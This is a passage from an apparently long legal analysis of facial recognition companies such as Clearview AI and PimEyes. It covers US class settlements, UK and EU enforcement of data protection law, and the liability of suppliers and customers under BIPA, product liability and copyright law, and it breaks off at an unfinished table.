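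| Claimant's state | Shares | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | 10 | about $584 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 5 | about $292 |
| Any other | 1 | about $58 |

The agreement placed no new limits on what Clearview could do. All eight of the original class representatives refused to support it. According to the lead lawyers, some of those representatives' attorneys preferred to seek only an injunction, others to keep litigating until Clearview was bankrupt, and others to pursue its customers. The lead lawyers found four new representatives.

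Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also objected, arguing that the payment was uncertain and that owning part of Clearview would not "redirect the company's moral compass." One class member, Lee, wrote to the court that she didn't care whether Clearview went bankrupt. She wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped," not "a tiny fraction of the profits from it."

Her complaint points to the oddest feature of the deal, which is that the victims would collect more if Clearview searched more faces and more agencies paid for it. The negotiators also limited the size of the victims' stake because they feared that a larger one would scare off the investors Clearview needed. But the alternative was probably to win in court and collect next to nothing.

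Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. She was somewhat reassured by the small number of objections (16) and requests to be left out (1,008). These low numbers are weak evidence of approval, because Clearview doesn't know the names of the people in its database, so nobody could write to them. The administrator relied mainly on online advertisements, which it estimated reached 70 percent of American adults. But an advertisement can appear on someone's screen without that person reading it or concluding that their own face is in the database.

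Clearview's settlement was similar in dollar value to other BIPA settlements, such as TikTok's for $92 million and Snap's for $35 million, but it was far larger relative to the company's value. By contrast, Facebook paid $650 million, less than 1 percent of its market value.

### The Seventh Circuit's ruling

Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. On July 13, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* correctly describes this as a ruling in the objectors' favor, but they lost on the points that concerned Clearview's conduct.

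Judge Hamilton, writing in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), saw no inherent defect in a settlement without an injunction. BIPA could not support a nationwide order for people outside Illinois, and the ACLU had already obtained most of the relief the law could support inside the state. The unjust enrichment claim was speculative because the plaintiffs did not allege that Clearview had hacked or tricked anyone to get the photos. Clearview was also unlikely to agree to give up its entire business.

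Hamilton accepted the 23 percent stake as well. He reasoned that its value was uncertain, like that of any stake in a young company, but that the realistic alternative was "a substantial risk of bankruptcy." Objectors complained that victims would profit from their own surveillance. He answered that they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and that it was up to legislatures to decide whether such a business should exist.

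Hamilton objected to who had negotiated the deal. Because the total was fixed, every extra share for an Illinois resident reduced someone else's payment. Yet every representative who approved the deal belonged to one of the four favored state groups, and no lawyer represented only the people who would get a single share. He wrote that the ratio of 10 to 5 to 1 might be fair, since BIPA claims are stronger, but the court couldn't tell without separate representation.

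That fault is easy to repair. The parties could appoint a representative and a lawyer for the one-share group, renegotiate the ratio, and return with the same 23 percent and still no injunction. Hamilton did not require them to keep the old terms, but if they do, he said Coleman must examine Clearview's revenue herself before deciding what the cash option is worth, and must consider why all eight original representatives were replaced. Nobody appears to have announced a new settlement by early December 2026. For now, the class has received no money and has not released its claims against Clearview.

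### Vermont's different route

Vermont's attorney general, TJ Donovan, sued Clearview without waiting for the private cases. He alleged, among other things, that Clearview had deceived Vermonters about whether they could have their images removed. Clearview again invoked free speech, along with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. In 2020 Judge Helen Toor rejected both defenses and let the case continue, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*. She held that the First Amendment does not protect poor security for biometric data or the alleged deception.

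A claim like this is attractive because a state can bring it without a biometric privacy law. But it concerns what a company tells people, so a company can fix the deception by describing its removal policy accurately and still keep every photo. Vermont evidently wanted more than that, since it later led the coalition of states that opposed the class settlement.

### What Clearview lost and what it kept

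The clearest effect of the ACLU's lawsuit was to shut Clearview out of the private market. Shops can no longer use Clearview to identify people on their security cameras, and a stalker can't buy an account. The order probably protects people less well from face search in general, because it binds only Clearview. PimEyes, the search engine the Harvard students used two years later, stayed open to the public.

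Opt-outs have also spread, though more because of state privacy laws than lawsuits. According to Hamilton, as states passed these laws, Clearview either extended its opt-out to their residents, as it did in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but New Yorkers still had no opt-out when Hamilton wrote in July.

Clearview kept its database, which more than tripled in size during the first two years of litigation. Neither the ACLU's settlement nor the class settlement required the company to stop scraping the web. It could also still sell to governments outside Illinois, though the suits hurt those sales for a while. Coleman wrote that both investment and government contracts had dried up during the litigation. Clearview recovered by concentrating on the customers it was still allowed to have. Ton-That said in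 early 2022 that it would focus on federal agencies, according to The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access*, and in 2024 he predicted annual revenue of $1 billion to $2 billion within five or ten years. His forecast is poor evidence of future sales, but by then investors had valued the company on the assumption that it would go on selling face searches to the government.

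## Can regulators enforce against a face search company based abroad?

Clearview's database also holds the faces of people in Europe, where regulators can fine a company without waiting for someone to sue it. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France, the Netherlands and the UK fined Clearview about €105 million in total, but the company has apparently paid none of it.

To stop a foreign company, a regulator has to show that its own country's law applies to what the company does abroad, and then make the company comply. In the UK, Clearview has spent four years arguing that the law doesn't apply. In the EU, it has mostly ignored the regulators, who have found no way to collect their fines.

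The relevant laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and the very similar version the UK kept after leaving the EU. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh (Library of Congress, *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation*, 2024). Biometric data such as faceprints gets extra protection.

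### Does a face search monitor anyone's behavior?

The GDPR applies to a company with no office in the EU only if its processing is "related to" offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behavior there. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). European regulators have therefore had to argue that face search is related to monitoring.

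UK courts have examined that argument most closely. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800. Six months earlier it had proposed a fine of more than £17 million, according to Ropes & Gray's *Facial recognition* (2022). The ICO also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete the data it had already collected.

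Clearview had no UK clients when the ICO issued the fine. Its clients were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama. A few British organizations had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and run 721 searches, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025).

Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. It won in October 2023, but lost on the question of monitoring. The tribunal reasoned that "a description of a person's behaviour will include a verb," so it counted driving, smoking and working as a nurse as behavior, but not a name or a height. Sample search results in evidence showed people's jobs, habits, relationships and arrests. The tribunal concluded that police who used such results to find a suspect were monitoring that person.

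Clearview argued that its clients, not Clearview, did the monitoring. The tribunal agreed, since Clearview's software sorts faces mathematically, without regard to what people are doing. But it held that Clearview's processing was still "related to" the monitoring, because the police could not have done it without the database. The tribunal pointed out that if the law covered only whoever did the monitoring, a company could escape it by splitting the work between separate legal entities.

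A law that applies to processing "related to" a harmful act can cover a company that supplies only one step, which matters whenever tools are combined. I-XRAY's face search, language model and address lookup came from different companies, and each could truthfully say that it did not identify strangers on the street. It is hard to decide how close the relation has to be. Clearview was an easy case because its database had no purpose other than its clients' searches, whereas a general-purpose language model has many purposes.

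### Does working for foreign police put a company out of reach?

Clearview won at the First-tier Tribunal in 2023 because its clients were foreign police. The GDPR does not cover data processing for activities "outside the scope of Union law." The tribunal reasoned that one country should not regulate another country's police, and that Clearview's processing was part of that police work. In Illinois, where BIPA exempts government contractors, Clearview also claimed more legal freedom because it served only governments.

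The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, had argued that when an officer uploads a photo, the officer's work and Clearview's become "two sides of the same coin," so regulating Clearview would indirectly regulate a foreign government. The judges answered that the officer and the company do separate jobs, one after the other. Clearview also scrapes photos and computes faceprints long before any officer uploads anything. The judges read the exclusion as covering only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security.

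State immunity can protect a private company that acts as a government's agent. Clearview did not claim to be one, and such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with its argument that it had nothing to do with monitoring. To support that argument, it had stressed that it was independent of its police clients and knew little about what they did with the results.

The Upper Tribunal also went further on monitoring, holding that collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring even if no human ever looks at it. The judges accepted a comparison with a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Clearview objected that it arranges its data by face, not behavior. The judges replied that anyone who wanted to follow people's behavior would arrange the data by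 person.

This reasoning fits Clearview well, but it's less clear which other services it covers. An ordinary web search engine also collects pages about people and makes them searchable by name. The judges gave weight to the purpose of a service, and Clearview had marketed its own as a way to learn about individuals, which might be enough to distinguish it from a search engine. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had said that merely gathering information about a person's behavior "might not" count as monitoring. The judges noted that this meant it sometimes could.

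The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the power to issue the fine and the order against Clearview AI. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* makes the ruling sound more final than it was.

Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and that the law can apply to services for foreign states. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, argued in writing that whether Clearview itself monitors people could settle the appeal. In its view, if Clearview does, its clients' status is irrelevant,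 because Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026.

Even if the ICO won completely, the case would return to the First-tier Tribunal. Four and a half years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke UK law or whether the fine was the right amount.

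### Can Clearview delete one country's faces?

The ICO's order assumes that Clearview can tell which faces belong to UK residents, but the First-tier Tribunal's findings suggest that it often can't. Social media sites usually strip location data from photos. In January 2022, Clearview searched three billion of its images and found location data on only 2 percent, compared with the 10 percent its chief executive had earlier estimated without checking.

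By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by about 75 million a day. If the 2 percent figure held for the whole database, about 400 million images carried a location. At that rate of growth, the company would collect another 400 million images, with or without locations, in less than six days, so deleting images once would achieve little unless the company also stopped collecting them.

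After the Illinois settlement, Clearview also stopped making faceprints from images on servers in Illinois and from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago." It could do the same for British servers and place names, but this would still miss a Londoner's photo on an American social network and would exclude photos of tourists visiting Britain.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview has argued a deletion order could end its business. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it can't separate British faces from the rest, full compliance might require it to discard a large part of its database. A regulator could reasonably answer that Clearview created this problem by collecting faces without recording whose they were. But a court may hesitate to let one country's regulator shut down a service in other countries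 too.

### What happened to the EU fines

The EU regulators avoided most of this litigation because Clearview rarely contested their decisions.

| Country | Date | Fine | Order | Paid or obeyed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data collected in Italy | No |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | No |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | No |
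| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for disobeying the 2022 order | No sign of payment |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative | No sign of compliance |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end violations, with further penalties | Not paid by mid-2025 |

Nobody seems to have reported a payment by Clearview in any country, but the evidence of nonpayment is stronger for some countries than others. *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024), an article in the Dutch trade publication Computable, reports that the French and Greek regulators could not get Clearview to pay. For Italy, the main evidence is CyberInsider's coverage of a complaint by one of Clearview's opponents, which reported that the company had neither paid its EU fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data. The evidence for the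 Netherlands comes from BABL AI's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*.

The EU fines total about €96 million, or $105 million at the exchange rate when the Dutch regulator announced its fine. That is nearly half of Clearview's value in January 2024. A company that expected to pay would have fought every fine, but Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable and didn't file an objection, so it lost the right to appeal.

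The Dutch regulator could not enforce its fine directly in New York, and it could not expect much help from American courts, which traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines. Most US states have adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and penalties. If Europeans sued Clearview for damages and won, an American court could in principle enforce the judgment, provided that the European court had proper jurisdiction over the company. Even then, Clearview could not afford to pay many such plaintiffs.

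The Dutch regulator treated Clearview's defiance of earlier sanctions as a sign of intent. Several earlier fines had gone unpaid, and the regulator imposed a larger one of €30.5 million. It also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if Clearview ignored its orders, but these are unlikely to worry the company if it doesn't expect to pay the original fine.

Lawmakers anticipated that companies abroad would be hard to deal with. The GDPR requires a foreign company that falls under it to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators and the public can contact, but this works only for companies that already intend to comply. Clearview never appointed one, and the Dutch regulator counted this as another violation, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

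A spokesperson for the Dutch regulator told Computable that the regulator could not shut down servers outside the EU and had no power to make internet providers block Clearview's website. The spokesperson added that blocking the site would achieve little because clients can run searches without it.

### Making executives personally liable

Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Dutch regulator, proposed in 2024 to pursue Clearview's directors as individuals. He said Dutch law already makes directors liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it, and fail to do so. The regulator had never tried this with a GDPR fine. It also looked into whether the authorities could arrest Clearview's directors if they entered the EU, and said it would ask for new legislation if nothing else worked.

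The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, took a similar route in October 2025 by filing a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for some violations, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Schrems said that even stolen bikes can lead to cross-border criminal procedures.

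A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. PPC Land's headline, *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, overstates this, since only a prosecutor could bring charges. If prosecutors did act, the threat to executives would still be limited as long as they stayed in the United States. But it would apply to them personally, so they couldn't dismiss it as easily as a fine against the company. An arrest warrant valid across the EU would make it risky for them to attend a conference in Paris or take a holiday in Greece. That probably wouldn't persuade the current managers to delete their database, but it might discourage investors or future executives with ties to Europe.

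### Canada and Australia

Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, while privacy commissioners were still investigating it, and so lost its last Canadian client, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. More than a year later, in December 2021, the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it had.

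Courts in British Columbia (2024) and Alberta (2025) agreed that provincial law applied to Clearview. But the Alberta court found that part of the province's privacy law unjustifiably limited free expression, because it also restricted ordinary search engines that index the web. The law required consent to use personal information, with only a narrow exception for published material such as books and newspapers. The court widened the exception, but a company in Alberta still needs a reasonable purpose for collecting public information. Clearview was still litigating in a Canadian appeals court in October 2025, according to Biometric Update.

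The Alberta ruling raises the same difficulty as the British one. A rule that covers every company collecting public information will also cover some that most people want to keep. A test of purpose handles this better than a ban on collection, but it leaves more to dispute in court.

Australia's regulator, which had investigated Clearview jointly with the ICO, ordered the company in 2021 to stop collecting Australians' faces and delete those it held. Clearview challenged the order, and a tribunal largely sided with the regulator in 2023. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced she would take no further action against Clearview, but did not say that it had complied. Her office had limited resources, and after the cases elsewhere she had little reason to expect further enforcement to work.

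### Penalties on local customers

Regulators had more power over Clearview's users than over the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the national police more than $300,000 for using Clearview illegally, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). The fine was about 1 percent of the later Dutch fine, but the police had an office and a budget in Sweden and had to obey Swedish law. The First-tier Tribunal noted that the ICO could likewise act against a British police force that used the service unlawfully.

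This kind of enforcement could have affected many organizations. BuzzFeed reported in 2020 that people at 2,228 organizations, including police forces and companies, had access to Clearview, most of them through free trials that usually lasted 30 days. Dutch police accounted for 51 to 100 searches. The justice minister later said that individual officers might have tried the site but that the police did not use it in their work. Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group whose complaint preceded the Dutch fine, still suspected that the police used it in their work but had no hard evidence.

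Local penalties probably helped keep Clearview out of Europe, although publicity seems to have mattered more at first. The British trial ended in March 2020, two months after the New York Times exposed the company and two years before the ICO's fine. An unpaid fine can still discourage police from using the service, because a police chief can't easily claim to have thought it was lawful after an official finding that it wasn't.

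Keeping Clearview out of a country protects people there from searches by their own police, who are the most likely to look for them, but it doesn't remove their faces from the database. A police force in Mexico can still search for a British tourist, though the First-tier Tribunal thought UK residents would appear less often in such searches.

Governments could also weaken this protection because they want to use face search themselves. After journalists used a face search tool in a successful hunt for a long-wanted German terrorist suspect, Germany's governing parties proposed in 2024 to let the federal police search public images in a similar way, according to the Library of Congress.

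### PimEyes

PimEyes has been even harder to trace than Clearview. Two Polish programmers started it in 2017, and a Seychelles company later took ownership. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic, bought it around the end of 2021 and ran it through a company in Dubai, while the website named a company in Belize. A regulator therefore had to work out whom to contact before it could make a legal case.

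The legal argument for applying the GDPR to PimEyes is simpler. PimEyes sells subscriptions to the public, including people in Europe, so a regulator can argue that it offers services there, without having to prove monitoring. The stranger in the photo is usually not the customer, but the Court of Appeal assumed, in a case that the Upper Tribunal discussed, that they need not be the same person. PimEyes also can't claim that it works only for foreign police.

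This has not been enough to stop PimEyes. The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, began investigating the company in 2021 and opened proceedings to fine it in December 2022. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO in November 2022. PimEyes was still in business three years later, when it answered Senator Blackburn's questions about immigration officers.

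Fining local customers was the measure best suited to Clearview, but it is hard to use against PimEyes, whose customers are mostly private individuals. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity," so someone who uploads a stranger's photo out of curiosity might be exempt. Even if the exemption did not apply, the regulator would have to identify the user, and PimEyes holds the account records.

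## When are the suppliers of the parts, or the customers, liable?

People who sue over a combination of tools have much the same problem as Europe's regulators. The integrator may be abroad, close to bankruptcy, or a student, so a lawyer has good reason to look among the suppliers and customers for someone who can pay, such as the company that made the camera, the cloud provider that ran the software, or the shop that bought the searches.

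American courts have considered the liability of suppliers and customers in biometric privacy, product liability and copyright cases. In all three areas, a supplier is usually not liable if it sells a sound tool and takes no part in the harmful step. Most of the dispute is over what counts as taking part.

### What "collect" and "possess" mean under BIPA

BIPA requires a company "in possession of" faceprints to publish a deletion schedule. A company that collects, captures, buys or otherwise obtains faceprints must get consent. The Act doesn't define any of these words, so suits against suppliers tend to depend on whether the company that made a tool also has the data the tool produces.

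Camera makers have often won these cases. A shopper named Jacobs, who saw security cameras at the entrance of a T.J. Maxx store in Chicago in December 2020, sued their maker, Hanwha Techwin, alleging that the cameras recognized faces. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2021, according to Privacy World's *Federal Court Kicks Data Privacy Class Action Against Third Party Technology Provider* (2021). The judge held that the consent duty applies only to a company that takes an active step to get the data, and that T.J. Maxx, not Hanwha, had done so. Jacobs had not alleged that Hanwha ran the cameras or stored anything they recorded.

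The results for dashboard cameras are less consistent. In 2022 an Illinois judge dismissed a suit against Samsara, whose cameras allegedly scan truck drivers' faces to identify them, according to National Law Review's *DashCam Developer Insulated From BIPA Liability* (2022). Lytx, which sells a similar camera, denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $4.25 million, as Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed* reports. The settlement covers about 85,000 drivers, which comes to about $50 each before legal fees.

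In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (August 2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, adopted a general test: possessing, collecting, capturing and obtaining data all require some control over the data, and control over the software is not enough. Samsung's Gallery app scans the photos on a phone, computes a faceprint for each face, and groups pictures of the same person. Users could not turn this off. Judge Lee compared the phone to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter's face. The company that sells the prism doesn't control the artist's portraits.

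Where the data goes matters a great deal under this test. The trial court's 2024 opinion in the same dispute, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America Inc*, describes an earlier suit against the medical equipment company Becton Dickinson. The judge there dismissed a complaint that didn't explain how biometric data reached the company. The plaintiffs then alleged that Becton Dickinson stored the data on its own servers, and the judge let them continue.

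Plaintiffs have to make such an allegation before they can demand the company's internal documents. Lee acknowledged this difficulty, but said patents and other public disclosures reveal a lot. They probably reveal more about how an app recognizes faces than about what data it sends back to its maker.

Mayer Brown lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) advised companies to keep biometric data on the user's device where they can. That protects a phone's owner if someone breaks into the company's servers, but it does much less for a stranger whom the owner photographs. A company that sold glasses that matched faces against a gallery stored on the wearer's phone would have a good argument that only the wearer had collected any biometric data.

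### Four suits against Amazon Web Services

Cloud providers face more legal risk than camera makers because their customers' data often passes through the providers' machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and ready-made AI tools, and plaintiffs have sued it over at least four products that other companies built.

| Integrator | What AWS supplied | Result for AWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
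| ProctorU, which supervises online exams | Rekognition, a face recognition tool | Judge refused to dismiss, 2023 |
| Wonolo, a job-search app | Rekognition | Judge dismissed the case, 2023 |
| Take-Two, maker of the video game NBA 2K | Cloud servers | Judge refused to dismiss, 2024; settled, 2025 |
| John Hancock, a financial company | Amazon Connect, a call-center platform | Won on appeal, 2026 |

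In the exam case (tracked in Law360's *Rivera v. Amazon Web Services Inc*), AWS said it had done all it could because its terms required customers to get consent. The judge was not persuaded. According to Biometric Update's *Key takeaways from recent BIPA biometric technology vendor decision*, AWS could have programmed Rekognition not to run until the student had consented. This is one of the few rulings to identify a practical step that a distant supplier could take.

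AWS's role in NBA 2K was more remote. The game scans players' faces to make avatars, and the plaintiff alleged that AWS stored his face data at each server it passed through. In *AWS Can’t Shake BIPA Lawsuit for Providing Services to NBA 2K*, the law professor Eric Goldman objected to the ruling against AWS and asked whether courts want such vendors to act "as a government deputy" and police their customers. AWS and the plaintiff settled on confidential terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Reaches Confidential Settlement in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2025), so no court decided how much a host must do.

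The Wonolo suit failed because AWS had too few links to Illinois for a court there to hear it (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Web Services Defeats Biometric Privacy Class Action*, 2023). Geography also helped AWS in the John Hancock case. John Hancock had connected Amazon's call-center platform to software from Pindrop, which allegedly computed voiceprints to verify callers' identities. Mehta's *Is Your Voiceprint Protected?* explains that AWS never obtained or stored the voiceprints and that its servers were in Virginia. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that having callers in Illinois did not bring AWS's conduct under the statute, writing that "Amazon had no interaction with Illinois whatsoever" (Beecher Local, *Biometrics privacy law's territorial reach limited, appeals court says*, 2026).

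Pindrop also escaped liability, under BIPA's exemption for financial institutions. The plaintiffs had not sued the integrator, John Hancock, which could presumably have claimed the same exemption. Since the other supplier, AWS, had no voiceprints, the federal case shows how a combination can leave nobody liable even under a strict statute. But Amazon failed to block a separate suit against AWS in an Illinois state court.

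### Apple's encryption and Amazon's virtual try-on

Apple supplied its own face recognition tool, so the plaintiffs in its case don't have to work out which of several companies made the faceprints. Its Photos app groups pictures by face, as Samsung's does, but it also copies faceprints to Apple's servers when a user's devices sync. Apple told the court in August 2026 that it could not have violated BIPA because it encrypts the faceprints once they leave the device, according to *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case* (Swift, 2026).

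Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected that defense on September 30, 2026. As Rijo explains, she held that Apple controls any data it can lock, move or delete, even if it can't read that data. She left three questions for trial: whether the faceprints are "scans of face geometry", whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on a user's device. The Samsung ruling gives Apple a strong argument on the third question. Rosenstengel also threw out the part of the case that concerned only cropped pictures of faces.

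If other judges accept her reasoning, it could apply to companies other than Apple. Any cloud provider can move or delete the files it hosts, so a host that stored another company's encrypted faceprints might be in possession of them, even if it didn't know what the files were. The consent duty is harder to apply to such a host, because that duty also depends on the host having taken an active step to obtain the data.

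AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) puts Apple's potential liability at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 under BIPA for each of 6.5 million people. Apple agrees that it did not ask Illinois users for written consent or publish a deletion policy for the faceprints.

Amazon's shopping app has a virtual try-on feature that draws lipstick or glasses onto a customer's live image. Amazon wrote one version, and a company called ModiFace developed another. The plaintiffs sued Amazon, which offered both to shoppers. *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (Scudder, 2025) upheld a class action for everyone who had used the feature in Illinois since September 2016. The class has more than 100,000 members, according to *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers* (Maatman and Zmick), so damages at the $1,000 rate would exceed $100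 million.

The Seventh Circuit held that whether Amazon collected face data has the same answer for everyone in the class, so one court can settle it for all of them. It did not decide what that answer is. Scudder wrote that the app sends product information to the phone, which then draws the lipstick on the face. If the phone also keeps the face data, the Samsung decision may have given Amazon a way to win against the whole class at once. The court refused to reconsider, and Amazon said in March 2026 that it would ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Mealey's, *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification*, 2026).

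### Macy's as a customer

The litigation that nearly gave the public 23 percent of Clearview also named one of its customers, the department store chain Macy's. Macy's bought access to Clearview to identify people on its security cameras, and the plaintiffs allege that it ran more than 6,000 searches. They wanted Macy's to serve as the representative defendant for over two hundred companies that had used the service.

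Macy's argued that it had only uploaded photos and never possessed anyone's faceprint. In January 2022 Judge Coleman let most of the claims continue. She wrote that Macy's could not "point the finger at the Clearview defendants" and ignore its own conduct, which allegedly included paying for access to the faceprints of millions of Illinois residents and profiting by preventing theft.

That ruling came four years before the Samsung test, and Macy's might do better now. It could argue that the faceprints stayed on Clearview's servers and that it received only photos and links. The plaintiffs could answer that every search made Clearview compute a new faceprint of the person on camera. That answer helps the shoppers Macy's searched for, at most a few thousand people, but it doesn't obviously help everyone else in the database.

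Macy's could afford a judgment that would bankrupt Clearview. But the 2025 settlement would have released Macy's along with the other defendants, and every funding method Coleman described for the payment relied on Clearview's value or revenue. After Hamilton threw out the settlement's approval in July 2026, the claims against Macy's remained unresolved. Suing customers works only against private ones, not police departments.

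### The component-parts rule in American product liability

Product liability law has dealt with combinations for much longer. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the usual rule in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

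- The component itself is defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The seller takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Suppose a company sells an electric motor with no defects to a firm that puts it in a meat grinder with no guard over the blades. The motor company is not liable when the grinder injures someone, but it might be if its engineers had helped to design the grinder. Building the motor to the buyer's specifications or giving general technical advice would not normally make the company liable. Without this rule, a motor company would need to become an expert in every machine its customers make.

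In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court recognized a wider duty in maritime law. Companies had sold the Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, and the Navy added the asbestos later. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part that the manufacturer knows, or should know, will make the whole dangerous, and if it has no reason to think users will realize this. Few AI components would meet that test, because they don't usually require the tools they are combined with. Camera glasses, for example, work without a face search engine.

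The rule has already come up in a case about AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging it had helped integrate its language models into the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her proceed against Google as a component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case shows only that a model developer can face such a claim for helping to integrate its model into a product.

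### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

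An injured person can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, if the product's maker integrated the component or authorized someone else to. But the component's maker has a defense if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. The motor company in the earlier example would probably escape liability in Europe too.

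Europe differs more in how a court decides whether a component is defective. The judge must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A European supplier may therefore have to explain why it did not design for an obvious combination, while an American supplier can usually say that it had no role in the integration. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers would have helped plaintiffs like those in the Samsung case, who could not see where the data went.

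The directive would still do little for most people identified through a face search. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. According to its preamble, a privacy violation does not by itself create liability.

### Lawful uses, inducement and knowledge in copyright

Copyright law has dealt with tools that do no harm until someone misuses them. Film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programs. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling a copying device does not make a company liable for its customers' infringement if the device is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later.

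Almost any general-purpose AI tool would pass that test, but lawful uses are not a complete defense. *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) involved two companies that distributed file-sharing software. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for music piracy, and earned more from advertising when people shared more files. The Court ruled unanimously that a company that promotes its product for copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that results, even if the product has lawful uses.

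These rulings left open whether a company is liable when it knows about misuse but does not encourage it. Sony Music and other record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, after sending it more than 160,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers.

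The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. It held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement, and that knowing they do so is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent in two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly closed off other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

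*Cox* therefore weakens the case for borrowing a knowledge standard from copyright, but a legislature could still write one for face search. For example, a statute could require a company to act once it receives a credible report that a particular user is stalking someone.

### Who would be liable for I-XRAY?

The table shows how the three bodies of law would apply if the students used their system on someone in Illinois. The last column applies the copyright test by analogy, on the assumption that identifying a stranger without consent is illegal.

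| Party | BIPA | Product liability | Copyright's test, by analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
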